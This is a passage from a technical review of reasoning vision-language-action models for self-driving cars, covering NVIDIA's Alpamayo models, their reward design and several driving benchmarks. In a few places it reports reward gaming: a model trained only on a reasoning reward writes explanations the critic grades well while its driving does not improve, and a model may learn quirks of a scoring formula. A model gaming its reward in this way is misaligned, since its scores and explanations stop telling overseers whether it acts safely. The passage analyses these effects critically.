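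To score agreement, a program translates the trajectory into simple movements such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate" and compares them with the behaviour stated in the trace. The score is 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 if either doesn't or if the program can't identify a decision in the trace. NVIDIA calls this consistency, and it is the same idea as reasoning-action coherence. It does not measure whether the decision is right, so if the trace states that the car will stop at the cones and the car does, the score is 1 even if there was no reason to stop.

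The trajectory score has three terms:

r_traj = λ₁‖x_pred − x_expert‖² + λ₂·C + λ₃·J

The first term measures how far the planned path is from the recorded driver's path. C is 1 if the planned path hits something and 0 otherwise, and J measures jerk, meaning abrupt changes in acceleration. All three are undesirable, so they have to count against the total.

Because reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, NVIDIA selects scenes where the probabilities the model assigns to its answers differ most from the rewards those answers receive, then adds a similar number of random scenes.

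A possible weakness is that this stage trains the VLM through its trajectory tokens, but the car follows the flow-matching decoder's output. The decoder receives the VLM's internal state, so better agreement may carry over to its output, but the training method alone does not guarantee this.

### What NVIDIA measured

NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 on its private recordings, in its own simulator, and with a critic it chose. The results are most useful for comparing versions of the model, because NVIDIA ran the same tests on the versions it compared.

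#### Planning on recorded scenes

The main result is up to 12% better planning in difficult scenes. In this open-loop test, each model proposed six trajectories, and NVIDIA measured the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. The error was 0.994 metres for a model trained only on trajectories and 0.868 metres for one that also learned from Chain of Causation traces. A third version, which wrote meta-actions but no reasons, had an error of 0.928 metres, so naming the action accounted for about half of the gain.

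On the more ordinary test set, the traces reduced the error by 4.8%, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres, when the models also knew the route. Without the route, the reduction was under 2%. This fits the idea that reasoning helps most in unusual scenes. However, the score for every model is based on the best of its six plans, and a real car has to choose one without knowing which will turn out best.

NVIDIA also tested whether training on more video would help. With the number of training steps fixed, training on 500,000 video segments instead of 100,000 reduced the error from 1.016 to 0.880 metres. Training on two million reduced it only slightly further, to 0.874 metres.

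#### Driving in simulation

NVIDIA ran the closed-loop test in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes from recordings. The test used 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. The model without reasoning left the drivable area in 17% of them and Alpamayo-R1 in 11%, which is the reported 35% reduction. The 25% reduction in close encounters is much weaker evidence, because the rate fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scene, and the margins of error were two to three percentage points.

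The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. After NVIDIA excluded close encounters from behind, the two models were almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres. In these simulations, other road users followed their recorded paths and could not react, so a car that braked unexpectedly might be hit by one that would have slowed down in reality. The test suggests that reasoning helped the car stay on the road, but provides little evidence about whether reasoning prevented collisions.

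NVIDIA's later summary, *LLM Info* (2026), says the 35% reduction was in close encounters, but the detailed results in *Alpamayo-R1* show that it was in driving off the road. NVIDIA also used the model to drive a test car in city traffic and reports that nobody had to intervene, but it doesn't say how far the car drove.

#### The effect of each reward

The reinforcement-learning tests used a small, half-billion-parameter version of the model. The table shows how this version changed as NVIDIA added rewards.

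| Training | Trajectory error | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Coherence (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and coherence rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With reasoning, coherence and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning. The critic's grade rose sharply, but the model's reasoning matched its trajectories less often than before, and the trajectories got slightly worse. A model can evidently learn to write better explanations without driving better. Adding the coherence reward fixed this. In one published example, the earlier model wrote that the car would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its trajectory stopped halfway and never started again. After training with the coherence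 reward, the trajectory included both steps.

NVIDIA's figures of 45% better reasoning and 37% better consistency come from the third row. With the safety reward added, which a developer would presumably want, the gains are about 42% and 34%. The 45% should also be discounted somewhat because the training used the same kind of critic that later graded the result, so the model may partly have learned to produce what the critic scores highly. The improvement is easy to see in another example, however. The earlier model missed construction barriers and described ordinary traffic on a wet road, while the retrained model identified the construction area and nudged right to avoid the barriers.

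### The released models

In December 2025, NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 1, a model with about 10 billion parameters. According to the README in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* code repository, the weights come from supervised fine-tuning, and the release does not include the reinforcement-learning version. Outsiders who test Alpamayo 1 are therefore testing a model that was not trained with the coherence reward. NVIDIA's best coherence scores come from a different model, about a twentieth of the size.

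NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B*, confirms that Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, did receive reinforcement learning. The model uses a newer VLM, Cosmos-Reason2, works with different numbers of cameras, and accepts instructions such as "turn left in 200m". NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) announced training scripts and human-verified reasoning labels, so other developers can repeat parts of the process on their own data.

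Alpamayo 2 Super followed in August 2026. It has 34 billion parameters, about 32 billion of them in the VLM, and uses up to seven cameras to cover the area all around the car. NVIDIA trained it on roughly 115,000 hours of driving, compared with 80,000 for the earlier models. NVIDIA also reports 3.7 million reasoning traces for the new model and three million for the earlier ones, but the model card for Alpamayo 1 gives 700,000.

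| Model | Reinforcement learning | Error on hard recorded scenes | AlpaSim score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | No | 1.22 m | 0.73 | not given |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 0.414 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Yes | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 | 0.433 |

The large improvement came with Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA attributes part of it to reinforcement learning, but the VLM also changed, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Tripling the model's size for Alpamayo 2 Super reduced the planning error by only half a centimetre. The larger model's simulator score is higher, but the margins of error overlap.

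The reasoning score comes from a benchmark of unusual scenes. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on it, higher than Alpamayo 2 Super, despite the latter's specialised training. However, GPT-5.5 does not produce trajectories as Alpamayo does, and Alpamayo 2 Super ranked first of 37 models on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes.

Besides a trace and a trajectory, Alpamayo 2 Super can output meta-actions and draw boxes around the objects it mentions. In the roadworks example, an engineer could check whether the box for "worker directing traffic" contains the worker or someone hailing a taxi. NVIDIA scored the meta-actions out of 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. The model scored 74.6 for steering and 61.9 for speed, so it was worse at decisions such as whether to slow down.

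The model can also write Chain of Causation labels for new recordings. NVIDIA used an internal judge model to score how similar these labels were to experts' labels on 8,000 clips. They scored 0.652, compared with 0.450 for labels from Qwen3-VL, a general VLM of similar size. NVIDIA reports the same two scores for question answering, so the scores for one of the two tasks may be a copying error.

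When a clip doesn't include the car's later motion, Alpamayo 2 Super can predict a trajectory and then explain it as if a driver had actually taken it. This is convenient but risky, because if the predicted car stops at the cones for no good reason, the model will still write a reason into the label, and the next model will learn from it.

These are teacher models for data centres. NVIDIA intends developers to distil them into smaller models for the car, and expects the first production vehicles with such models around late 2026 or early 2027.

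### Learning from simulated drives

All the training described in *Alpamayo-R1* is open-loop, so the model is never trained on the results of its own mistakes. If it steers slightly too far left around the cones, no later frame shows the view from that position.

In June 2026, NVIDIA introduced AlpaGym, a training system that lets the model drive in the AlpaSim simulator. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaGym* documentation, the simulator sends the model camera images, the car's motion and the route. The model returns a trajectory, the simulator moves the car along it, and the cycle repeats. At the end of the drive, the system calculates a reward and updates the model with GRPO. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* adds a learned traffic model so that other road users can react to the car.

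NVIDIA suggests starting with a simple reward:

Reward = progress − 10 × collision − 5 × off-road − 0.01 × distance from the recorded path

This reward discourages needless stopping, because a car that waits at the cones forever makes no progress. But it has no term for traffic rules or for people who direct traffic, so a car that drives past a STOP paddle without hitting anything scores better than one that waits. The reward also doesn't score the reasoning trace, so developers who want the trace to keep matching the car's path need to add a term for that. NVIDIA recommends adding terms for whatever failures appear in the simulated drives.

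AlpaGym initially supported only Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA's guide shows how to run the training but gives no before-and-after results, so the benefit for this model remains unproven.

### Checking a plan before acting on it

Alpamayo-R1 writes its reasons before it produces a trajectory. The model in *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025), also built largely at NVIDIA, starts by proposing a plan. It then reasons about what would happen if the car followed that plan, revises the plan if necessary, and produces the trajectory.

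The first plan is a timetable of meta-actions for the next 6.4 seconds, covering speed, turning and lane changes. For the roadworks, it might be to keep speed, go straight and stay in the lane. The model can then write that this would take the car into the cones, and change the plan to slow down and move left. After the first plan, the model writes either "Thinking:" and criticises the plan, or "Action:" and continues to the trajectory without checking it.

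To teach this, the researchers needed examples of bad plans. They ran an earlier version of the model on its training scenes twice, once with its own meta-actions and once with the correct ones. If the correct meta-actions gave a better trajectory, and the model's own gave an error above half a metre, the choice of meta-actions was probably at fault. For those scenes, a larger VLM wrote a short explanation of what was wrong and how to fix it. In training, the researchers left the bad plan out of the loss so that the model would not learn to imitate it.

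The full system had a 17.6% lower trajectory error than a model that output only trajectories, and 20.5% fewer of its planned paths led to collisions. The tests were open-loop and used NVIDIA's private data. The comparisons below show where the improvement came from. All versions use meta-actions, and the error is again for the best of six trajectories.

| Version | Scenes in which it checked its plan | Error |
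|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 0.841 m |
| Extra training on the selected scenes, without the written criticism | None | 0.791 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, with checking blocked | None | 0.790 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, free to choose | 15% | 0.765 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, forced to check | 100% | 0.932 m |

About two-thirds of the gain came from more practice on difficult scenes, and the model kept that part even when it could not write any self-criticism. The remaining third came from the self-criticism. However, the average error over all six trajectories was lower with self-criticism blocked, at 1.49 metres compared with 1.56. The evidence that self-criticism improves the plan is therefore mixed.

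Forcing the model to criticise every plan made it perform worse than it did with no extra training. Its revised meta-actions matched the correct ones less well than its first attempts did, probably because it had seen criticism only in scenes where the first plan was bad and so found faults in good plans too. When the model could choose whether to check a plan, it did so more often in difficult scenes, as the researchers wanted.

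Other developers use criticism only during training. *Intend, Reflect, Refine* (2026) describes ELF-VLA as using a teacher model to diagnose failures and supply corrected trajectories for the driving model to learn from. Counterfactual VLA has no separate model to check its plans on the road. The same network writes the plan and the criticism from the same images, so if it misreads them while planning, it will probably misread them the same way while criticizing the plan.

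## Tests on rare scenes, and whether reasoning improves driving

NVIDIA measured most of the gains in the previous section on private recordings, using the distance between the planned path and the driver's actual path. Other research groups have since published collections of rare scenes, with scoring that allows for more than one good manoeuvre. Models that reason in words often do well on these tests. But many of them are also larger or trained on more data than the models they are compared with, so a high score does not prove that the reasoning helped.

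### Why distance from one path misleads

Scoring a plan by its average distance from the recorded car can favour a plan that leaves the road over one that is merely slow. Suppose the recorded driver goes straight along a street at 10 metres per second for five seconds. A plan that stays in the lane at 8 metres per second falls two metres further behind every second, so its average distance from the recorded car is 5 metres. A second plan keeps the right speed but drifts sideways by one metre per second and ends up on the pavement. Its average distance is 2.5 metres, so it scores twice as well. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by a group that develops open driving models, gives a similar example, in which a change of speed scores worse than a swerve off the road.

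One remedy, used by the NAVSIM benchmark, is to simulate the plan for a few seconds and score its safety, comfort and progress. Xu and colleagues object that such scores need precise positions for every obstacle, which is impractical for something like a flock of birds. The scores also penalise a car heavily for leaving the road, even if it does so to avoid a crash.

### Human ratings of several trajectories

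For Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset, Xu and colleagues had people rate three trajectories per scene. The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, split into 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Hand-written rules and a language model picked out about 0.1% of the miles in Waymo's logs, and people then rejected roughly 70% of that selection. The scenes fall into 11 groups, such as intersections, debris and construction. The construction group covers people in uniform who direct traffic, so it probably includes scenes like the roadworks described earlier.

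A model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion, and a command to go left, right or straight on. The command does not cover small manoeuvres such as steering around cones, so the model has to work those out from the images.

To produce the ratings, labellers mark the moment when the car has to respond. Another model proposes up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds, and a program narrows them to about a dozen. Raters choose three of these, including at least one good one, and each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more if there are several problems. Under these rules, a car that stops at the cones for no reason might lose only two points.

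The Rater Feedback Score compares a model's plan with each rated trajectory after three seconds and again after five:

m = max(Δ_long / τ_long, Δ_lat / τ_lat)

score = s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' score for the trajectory. Δ_long is how far the plan is ahead of or behind that trajectory, Δ_lat is how far it is to one side, and each τ is the tolerance in that direction. A plan within both tolerances gets the full s. Outside them, the score falls tenfold for each additional distance equal to the tolerance. At 11 metres per second or more, the tolerances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. At walking pace, they are half as large.

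At each of the two times, only the highest of the plan's three scores counts. The final score is the average of these two scores, with a minimum of 4.

Suppose the raters gave 10 points to a trajectory that passes the cones at 5 metres per second. The lengthwise tolerance after three seconds is 2.75 metres. A model that takes the same path but is 3.3 metres behind at that time has an m of 1.2, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. If it is within the tolerance after five seconds, it scores 10 for that time and about 8.2 overall.

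Because the minimum score is 4, many bad plans get the same score. A plan that hits the worker gets 4 points, and so does a safe plan that resembles none of the rated trajectories.

Xu and colleagues checked the Rater Feedback Score in Waymax, a driving simulator. The simulated car followed the rated trajectories while other road users reacted to it, and the researchers recorded collisions, progress, departures from the road and similar results. The best trajectory according to the score was also the best in these closed-loop tests in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the distance measure. This is good evidence that the raters can recognise safe driving, but weaker evidence about how well a model would drive, because the simulated car followed fixed paths, whereas a model has to keep planning new ones as the scene changes.

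The choice of measure also affects which models look good. Among the submissions to WOD-E2E, WayNet had one of the smallest distances from the recorded paths but a much lower Rater Feedback Score than most. HMVLM, a model that writes out its reasoning, showed the opposite pattern.

### A score that includes the instruction

Wagner and colleagues recorded their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, in south-west Germany. It has 1,000 nine-second scenarios, including road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 kilometres per hour. Night driving is common, but it also counts as long-tail because it is scarce in nuScenes, their comparison dataset. The instructions are more detailed than Waymo's, for example "overtake truck driving on the right". In some scenarios, traffic or an obstacle makes the instruction impossible to follow.

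Their multi-manoeuvre score runs from 0 to 10. Each scenario has three reference trajectories, whose scores come from this table:

| What the reference trajectory does | No comfort fault | One fault | Two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives like the expert | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Makes the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Drives reasonably but ignores the instruction | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Leaves the road without crashing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
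| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plan has a comfort fault if its jerk is more than 44% higher than the reference's, and another if its path is more than 6% more winding. For the first three rows, the program multiplies the score of the most similar reference by a similarity s. Within a tolerance λ, s is 1. Beyond it, s depends on the distance d between the plan and the reference:

s = 1 − (d − λ)/λ, but not less than 0

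In the roadworks example, the instruction is to drive straight on. The expert follows the worker's wave past the cones. A second reference takes the same path 20% more slowly, and a third turns into a side street before the cones. If a model's plan also passes the cones, but so slowly that it ends 5 metres short of the slow reference, and the tolerance is 4 metres, its similarity is 1 − (5 − 4)/4, or 0.75. The plan also brakes abruptly, with 50% more jerk than the slow reference, which lowers that reference's score from 7 to 6. The plan therefore gets 0.75 × 6, or 4.5 points.

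A plan that matches no reference usually gets 3.5 points, minus deductions for any comfort faults. A plan to stop smoothly at the first cone would probably get 3.5, only one point less than the slow plan that followed the worker's signal. A plan that would hit the worker could also get 3.5, unless one of the three references showed a similar crash.

Wagner and colleagues compared their score with closed-loop results for SimLingo, the single model described earlier, in the CARLA simulator. The correlation was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. Distance from the expert's path had a correlation of −0.45, which is negative because larger distances go with worse driving. The new score is the better predictor, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in the closed-loop results.

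### Selecting scenes by how the car reacted

*nuReasoning*, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the self-driving company Motional, has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each. To find them, the researchers cut Motional's logs into more than 100,000 candidates of 30 seconds each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each candidate from 1 (normal driving) to 10 (extremely rare and dangerous events). A clip with an unusual object could get a high rating only if the object changed what the car did, for example by making it brake, yield or change lanes.

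Human experts checked every candidate that scored 5 or more and accepted 81.72% of them. They marked the moment when the car had to decide, and each final clip covers the ten seconds before and after it.

The selection rule sensibly leaves out roadworks that a car can simply drive past. But it may also leave out scenes in which the car should have reacted and didn't. Most of the selected scenes are only moderately unusual, with about 81% rated 5 or 6 and 0.4% rated 9 or 10. Work zones make up 42.8% of the training clips.

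The dataset has three kinds of reasoning labels. Spatial labels give the positions, distances and movements of objects. Decision labels name what the car did and explain why. Counterfactual labels rate other actions the car could have taken. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the decision labels using the car's later path as an input, so some explanations may contain the hindsight that NVIDIA's labelling rules were meant to prevent.

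One expert checked each decision and counterfactual label, and a second audited the result. Before corrections, the experts agreed with 84.69% of the decision labels and 76.11% of the counterfactual ones. They then corrected the errors and removed cases they could not resolve, so the final labels should be more accurate.

The planning score multiplies two safety terms by a weighted sum:

Score = 100 × C × D × (0.3P + 0.2K + 0.5H)

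C is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a fixed object, and 0 if it hits another road user. D is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. P measures progress and K measures comfort. H measures how close the end of the plan is to the end of the recorded path, and is 1 if they are within a metre of each other and 0 if they are 8 metres or more apart.

Half of the weighted sum therefore depends on a single recorded path. If the driver at the roadworks waited for a second wave while the model safely drove 8 metres after the first, the model could score at most 50. The two safety terms do not depend on the recorded path, so they are useful to look at separately.

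### Scores with and without written reasoning

Wagner and colleagues tested published driving models on KITScenes without retraining them. The first three in the table do not reason in words.

| Model | Reasoning model | Mean score | Median score | Distance from expert's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.74 | 2.5 | 17.67 m |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 3.5 | 10.90 m |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 3.5 | 10.04 m |
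| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 2.5 | 22.12 m |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.5 | 3.70 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.5 | 3.30 m |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 3.5 | 2.51 m |

The results only partly support Wagner and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. The two Alpamayo models have a clear lead, but AutoVLA scored lower than two of the three models without reasoning and had the largest distance error. The medians also weaken the conclusion, because UniAD, DMAD and Alpamayo 2 all have a median of 3.5, the usual score for a plan that matches no reference. Alpamayo 2's higher average therefore comes from the scenes it handled well, and it still did poorly in about half of all scenes.

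The models also differ in much more than reasoning. Alpamayo 2 is presumably Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA trained on about 115,000 hours of driving and whose VLM alone has 32 billion parameters. The usual public version of UniAD was trained on nuScenes, which *nuReasoning* lists at 5.6 hours. A model trained on so little data from one set of cameras may struggle with a different car in Germany whether or not it can reason.

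Wagner and colleagues also prompted general-purpose models to reason and plan. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.05 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.18, both higher than all three driving models that planned without reasoning. Neither is built for driving, and each received only one front-camera image, the past trajectory and the instruction. This suggests that general knowledge is useful in rare scenes, as proponents argue. But Molmo2-ER, a robotics model that also reasoned before planning, scored 2.15, lower than any driving model in the table.

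#### What separates the WOD-E2E entries

The results from Waymo's dataset are closer. Xu and colleagues describe six entries in detail as of late 2025:

| Entry | Writes reasoning first | Other training data | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | None reported | 7.543 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | nuPlan, nuScenes | 7.556 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | CARLA, NAVSIM, Waymo's perception dataset | 7.717 |
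| HMVLM | Yes | None | 7.736 |
| UniPlan | No | nuPlan | 7.779 |
| Poutine | Yes | CoVLA | 7.986 |

Poutine, which won Waymo's 2025 challenge, generates a reasoning trace and then a trajectory as text. AutoVLA and HMVLM work in much the same way, and all three use versions of the VLM Qwen2.5. Yet AutoVLA scored 0.43 points less than Poutine and only slightly more than Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight network with no language model. The three reasoning entries average 7.76, almost the same as the 7.75 average for DiffusionLTF and UniPlan, which turn random noise into a trajectory much as Alpamayo's decoder does.

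Written reasoning alone therefore can't explain Poutine's lead. Xu and colleagues point to differences in training data, reasoning style, and reinforcement learning. Poutine's reward was the Rater Feedback Score itself. AutoVLA's reward was based on distance from the recorded path, which the earlier example showed to be a poor guide, and HMVLM used no reinforcement learning.

Xu and colleagues think the reward is the main reason reinforcement learning helped Poutine more than it helped AutoVLA. If they are right, part of Poutine's lead comes from training directly for the test. Such training is legitimate because human ratings are a sensible target, but a model can also learn quirks of the scoring formula. For example, it might learn to stay just inside the tolerances, which would raise its score without making it safer.

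A reasoning model may drive better than another model for at least three reasons. The text it writes while driving may improve its plan. Training on explanations may improve the network even if it never writes any while driving. Or the model may have more parameters or better training data. Comparisons between finished models don't separate these causes, so experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative.

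### Reasoning while driving

*nuReasoning* tested whether a model plans better when it writes out its reasoning, using nuVLA, which is built on a two-billion-parameter VLM. The researchers trained two versions with decision labels. One planned directly from the images and instructions, while the other first wrote a meta-action and a reasoning trace, which its trajectory decoder could then use.

The version that wrote out its reasons scored 70.23, compared with 70.91 for the version that didn't, and took about 8.5 times as long to produce each plan. The difference in score could be chance, because scores for the version without text varied by about 0.4 points between training runs. The test therefore provides no evidence that writing out reasons improved planning, but it covered only one fairly small model, and a larger one might benefit more.

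Wagner and colleagues likewise found that removing the reasoning from four published models changed their scores only slightly (discussed in a later section).

The evidence that reasoning improves driving is less direct. Alpamayo-R1 planned better in difficult scenes than a version without reasoning traces, but it had also learned from the traces during training, so the improvement could have come from that training, from reasoning while driving, or from both. Counterfactual VLA's self-criticism had mixed results.

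### Reasoning as a training signal

The case for training on explanations is much stronger. In its main experiment, *nuReasoning* trained versions of nuVLA with the same architecture, clips and recorded trajectories, and varied only the reasoning labels. None of these versions wrote reasoning at test time. The table gives each version's average over three training runs from different random starting points.

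| Reasoning labels used in training | Planning score | Plans that stayed on the drivable area | Similarity to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.52 | 91.67% | 55.14 |
| Spatial | 70.18 | 93.52% | 61.70 |
| Decision | 71.51 | 94.74% | 61.48 |
| Decision and counterfactual | 72.33 | 95.89% | 61.41 |
| All three | 72.86 | 96.08% | 61.95 |

With all three kinds of labels, the score rose by 8.34 points, far more than the variation between runs. In the single run the researchers report as their main result, the score rose from 64.98 to 73.09, and the average distance from the recorded path fell from 1.94 to 1.56 metres.

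The gain comes from more than closer imitation of the driver. The share of plans that left the drivable area fell from about 8.3% to 3.9%, and the collision term also improved. The version with all three kinds of labels ranked first under each of four other sets of weights for progress, comfort and similarity.

It is less clear whether the model learned to reason. Spatial labels, which mostly describe where things are and how they move, produced about two-thirds of the full gain on their own. At the roadworks, such a label might give the worker's distance from the car but not what the wave permits the car to do. *LEAD* (2025) also reports better results on Waymo's benchmark after adding labels for perception, the task of detecting and locating what is around the car. At least part of the benefit may therefore come from giving the network more information about each scene, whether or not that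 information explains a decision.

Decision labels name the manoeuvre that the recorded car made, so they repeat some of the planning target in words. They may help the network learn which features of the scene go with which manoeuvre. A useful control would be to train on labels of the same length that name the correct manoeuvre but give shuffled or irrelevant reasons. If the score stayed the same, the improvement would not come from the explanations.

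Adding decision labels to spatial ones raised the overall score from 70.18 to 71.19 but lowered similarity to the driver from 61.70 to 60.08. *nuReasoning* suggests that a named decision does not specify the timing, speed or exact position of the manoeuvre. For example, "nudge left" could describe either a wide or a narrow path around the worker.

All of these tests were open-loop, but they show that developers can benefit from written reasoning without making the car wait for text.

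### More data and larger models

Training data had a larger effect than reasoning labels in the same benchmark. A version of nuVLA trained on NAVSIM's data, without reasoning labels, scored 52.63 on *nuReasoning*'s test scenes. The same design scored 64.98 when trained on *nuReasoning*'s own clips, again without reasoning labels. The difference of 12.35 points is about one and a half times the gain from all the reasoning labels together. Part of it probably comes from a closer match between training and test data, since the two datasets differ in their cameras as well as their scenes.

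The amount of training data also seems to matter. The researchers randomly removed work-zone clips until such clips made up 20% of the training set, which by a rough calculation removed more than a quarter of all clips. The full model's score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. Because the researchers did not replace the clips, the experiment cannot separate the effect of having fewer work-zone clips from the effect of having a smaller training set.

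The evidence from the Waymo entries is mixed. *Open X-AV* presents DiffusionLTF, a simple end-to-end model that took second place in the 2025 challenge, as evidence for training on many pooled datasets. Xu and colleagues think extra data helped the language-model entries more, perhaps because reasoning lets them apply lessons from one dataset to another, but they did not test this by removing the reasoning. More data also does not guarantee a better score, since HMVLM beat AutoVLA with no extra driving data.

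#### A small model without reasoning

A result from November 2026 suggests that a model can drive well without writing out its reasoning or being very large. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a driving model with 68 million parameters that writes no reasoning. KE:SAI reports that the model beat Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator. Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters, nearly 150 times as many.

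The small model receives the current front-camera image, another from one second earlier, and the car's speed. It can also receive up to three points on the intended route, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. KE:SAI trained it on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1. Training took less than a day on one machine with eight graphics processors.

KE:SAI designed the training to prevent two shortcuts. Because cars usually keep roughly the same speed, a network can learn to continue at its current speed and then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. It can also learn to steer towards every route point, even one that lies off the road. At the roadworks, a network that had learned both shortcuts might drive into the cones without slowing down because the route continues behind them.

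The training therefore has three stages. In the first, the network learns to recognise the road and the objects on it. In the second, it learns to drive, given the car's speed but no route points. In the third, it learns to use the route points, but KE:SAI removes each one with a probability of 91%. All three route points are missing in about 75% of the examples (0.91³ ≈ 0.75), so the network still has to rely on the images. Like Alpamayo, it produces its path by flow matching.

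The two models differ in almost every respect, so this result does not show that Alpamayo would drive as well without its reasoning. The small model's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes, which may have helped it handle the simulator's artificial images. If it also received route points in the test, it had information that the released Alpamayo 1 could not use, because NVIDIA added route guidance only in version 1.5. The comparison covers driving in AlpaSim generally, so the small model's advantage may not extend to rare scenes where the car has to interpret a sign or a gesture.

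KE:SAI also has a stake in the result, since it built the winning model. But it has published the weights, code and training method, so others can check the result. With NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, it runs a public AlpaSim competition in which models drive through private scenes from nine countries. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) reports that the organisers recalculated the competition's results in October because the software had recorded failures that did not happen. Closed-loop tests avoid the problem of comparing a plan with one recorded path, but they depend on the simulator scoring the drive correctly.

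## Construction zones, emergency vehicles, hand signals and unclear signs

An average score over all rare scenes doesn't show which ones a model can handle. Roadworks, emergency vehicles, people directing traffic, and signs that are hard to read or contradict each other can either override the ordinary rules or make them hard to apply.

A model can go wrong in three ways. It can miss or misread a cue, such as a worker at the cones waving. It can recognise the cue but apply the wrong rule, such as obeying a green light instead of the worker. Or it can apply the right rule but choose a bad manoeuvre, such as following the worker's signal by pulling out in front of an oncoming car. More training images may reduce missed cues, but they won't correct a model that gives a green light priority over a police officer.

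Researchers can separate these failures by giving the model part of the answer. If it plans badly from the images alone but well once told that the worker is waving cars through, it missed the cue. If it plans well only when also told that the wave overrides the solid line, it had the wrong rule. If the plan is still bad with both pieces of information, the model failed to plan the manoeuvre itself. Few tests work this way, so researchers often have to infer the cause of a failure from typical errors.

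### Which instruction counts

The Convention on Road Traffic puts the instructions of authorised officials first. Traffic lights come next and take precedence over signs that regulate priority, so a green light overrides the give-way sign next to it. The convention has no general ranking of signs against road markings, leaving that to national law.

An emergency vehicle with its lights and siren on doesn't fit neatly into this order, because it changes who has priority without showing each driver what to do. The convention requires drivers to leave room for it and stop if necessary.

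The ranking is short and easy to learn. Deciding whether it applies is harder, because the model has to judge whether a person in a vest has authority, whether a sign is meant for the vehicle's lane, and whether a temporary sign has replaced a permanent one.

### Construction zones

At roadworks, cones and barriers mark where cars may drive, but the old lane markings often remain visible and lead the wrong way. The model has to ignore markings that it should obey almost everywhere else.

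When two-way traffic shares a single lane, the car also has to work out who goes next. *GEMS-RAG* (2026), which tests question answering on engineering standards, lists the ways to control this traffic: flaggers, a flag passed between drivers, a pilot car, temporary traffic lights, or stop and yield signs. The right plan depends on which is used. The car should wait for a pilot car and then follow it through, but at a yield sign it has to judge for itself whether the lane is clear.

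#### Reading the scene

The main public collection is *ROADWork* (2024), which has annotated images and videos of work zones. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) reports that it contains 1,186 scenarios and calls it the first dataset designed for driving through work zones. Earlier research was mostly about detecting them.

General-purpose models had trouble interpreting the work-zone signs in *ROADWork* and described its scenes poorly. Fine-tuning on the dataset raised the description score by 32.8 points on SPICE, which measures how well the objects, attributes and relations in a description match those in human descriptions. The fine-tuned models' descriptions still included many elements that were not in the scenes, a problem covered in a later section.

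When the researchers also gave the model the output of a specialised work-zone detector, the score rose by another 3.9 points. This resembles the method of supplying the cue. It suggests that some of the remaining errors came from misperceiving the scene, although a more accurate description doesn't guarantee that the model will plan better.

#### Connecting the cones to a plan

*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main problem comes after detection, because VLMs can detect cones and barriers but base their reasoning on familiar things, such as lane markings and permanent signs. In the roadworks example, the model might mention the cones in its trace but then apply the wrong rule, concluding that the light is green and the car should continue in its lane.

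Their remedy adapts NVIDIA's Chain of Causation labels. A perception program first extracts facts about the work zone and passes them to the labelling model, so that its explanations refer to the cones rather than the painted lines. Training on these labels reduced the average distance from the recorded path by 9.0% compared with training on trajectories alone. Reinforcement learning that rewards consistency reduced it by a further 3.0%.

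These gains are modest, and they were measured with an open-loop metric on which the wrong plan can score higher, as the previous section showed. As with *nuReasoning*'s labels, the benefit may come from extra information about where things are rather than from the causal explanations.

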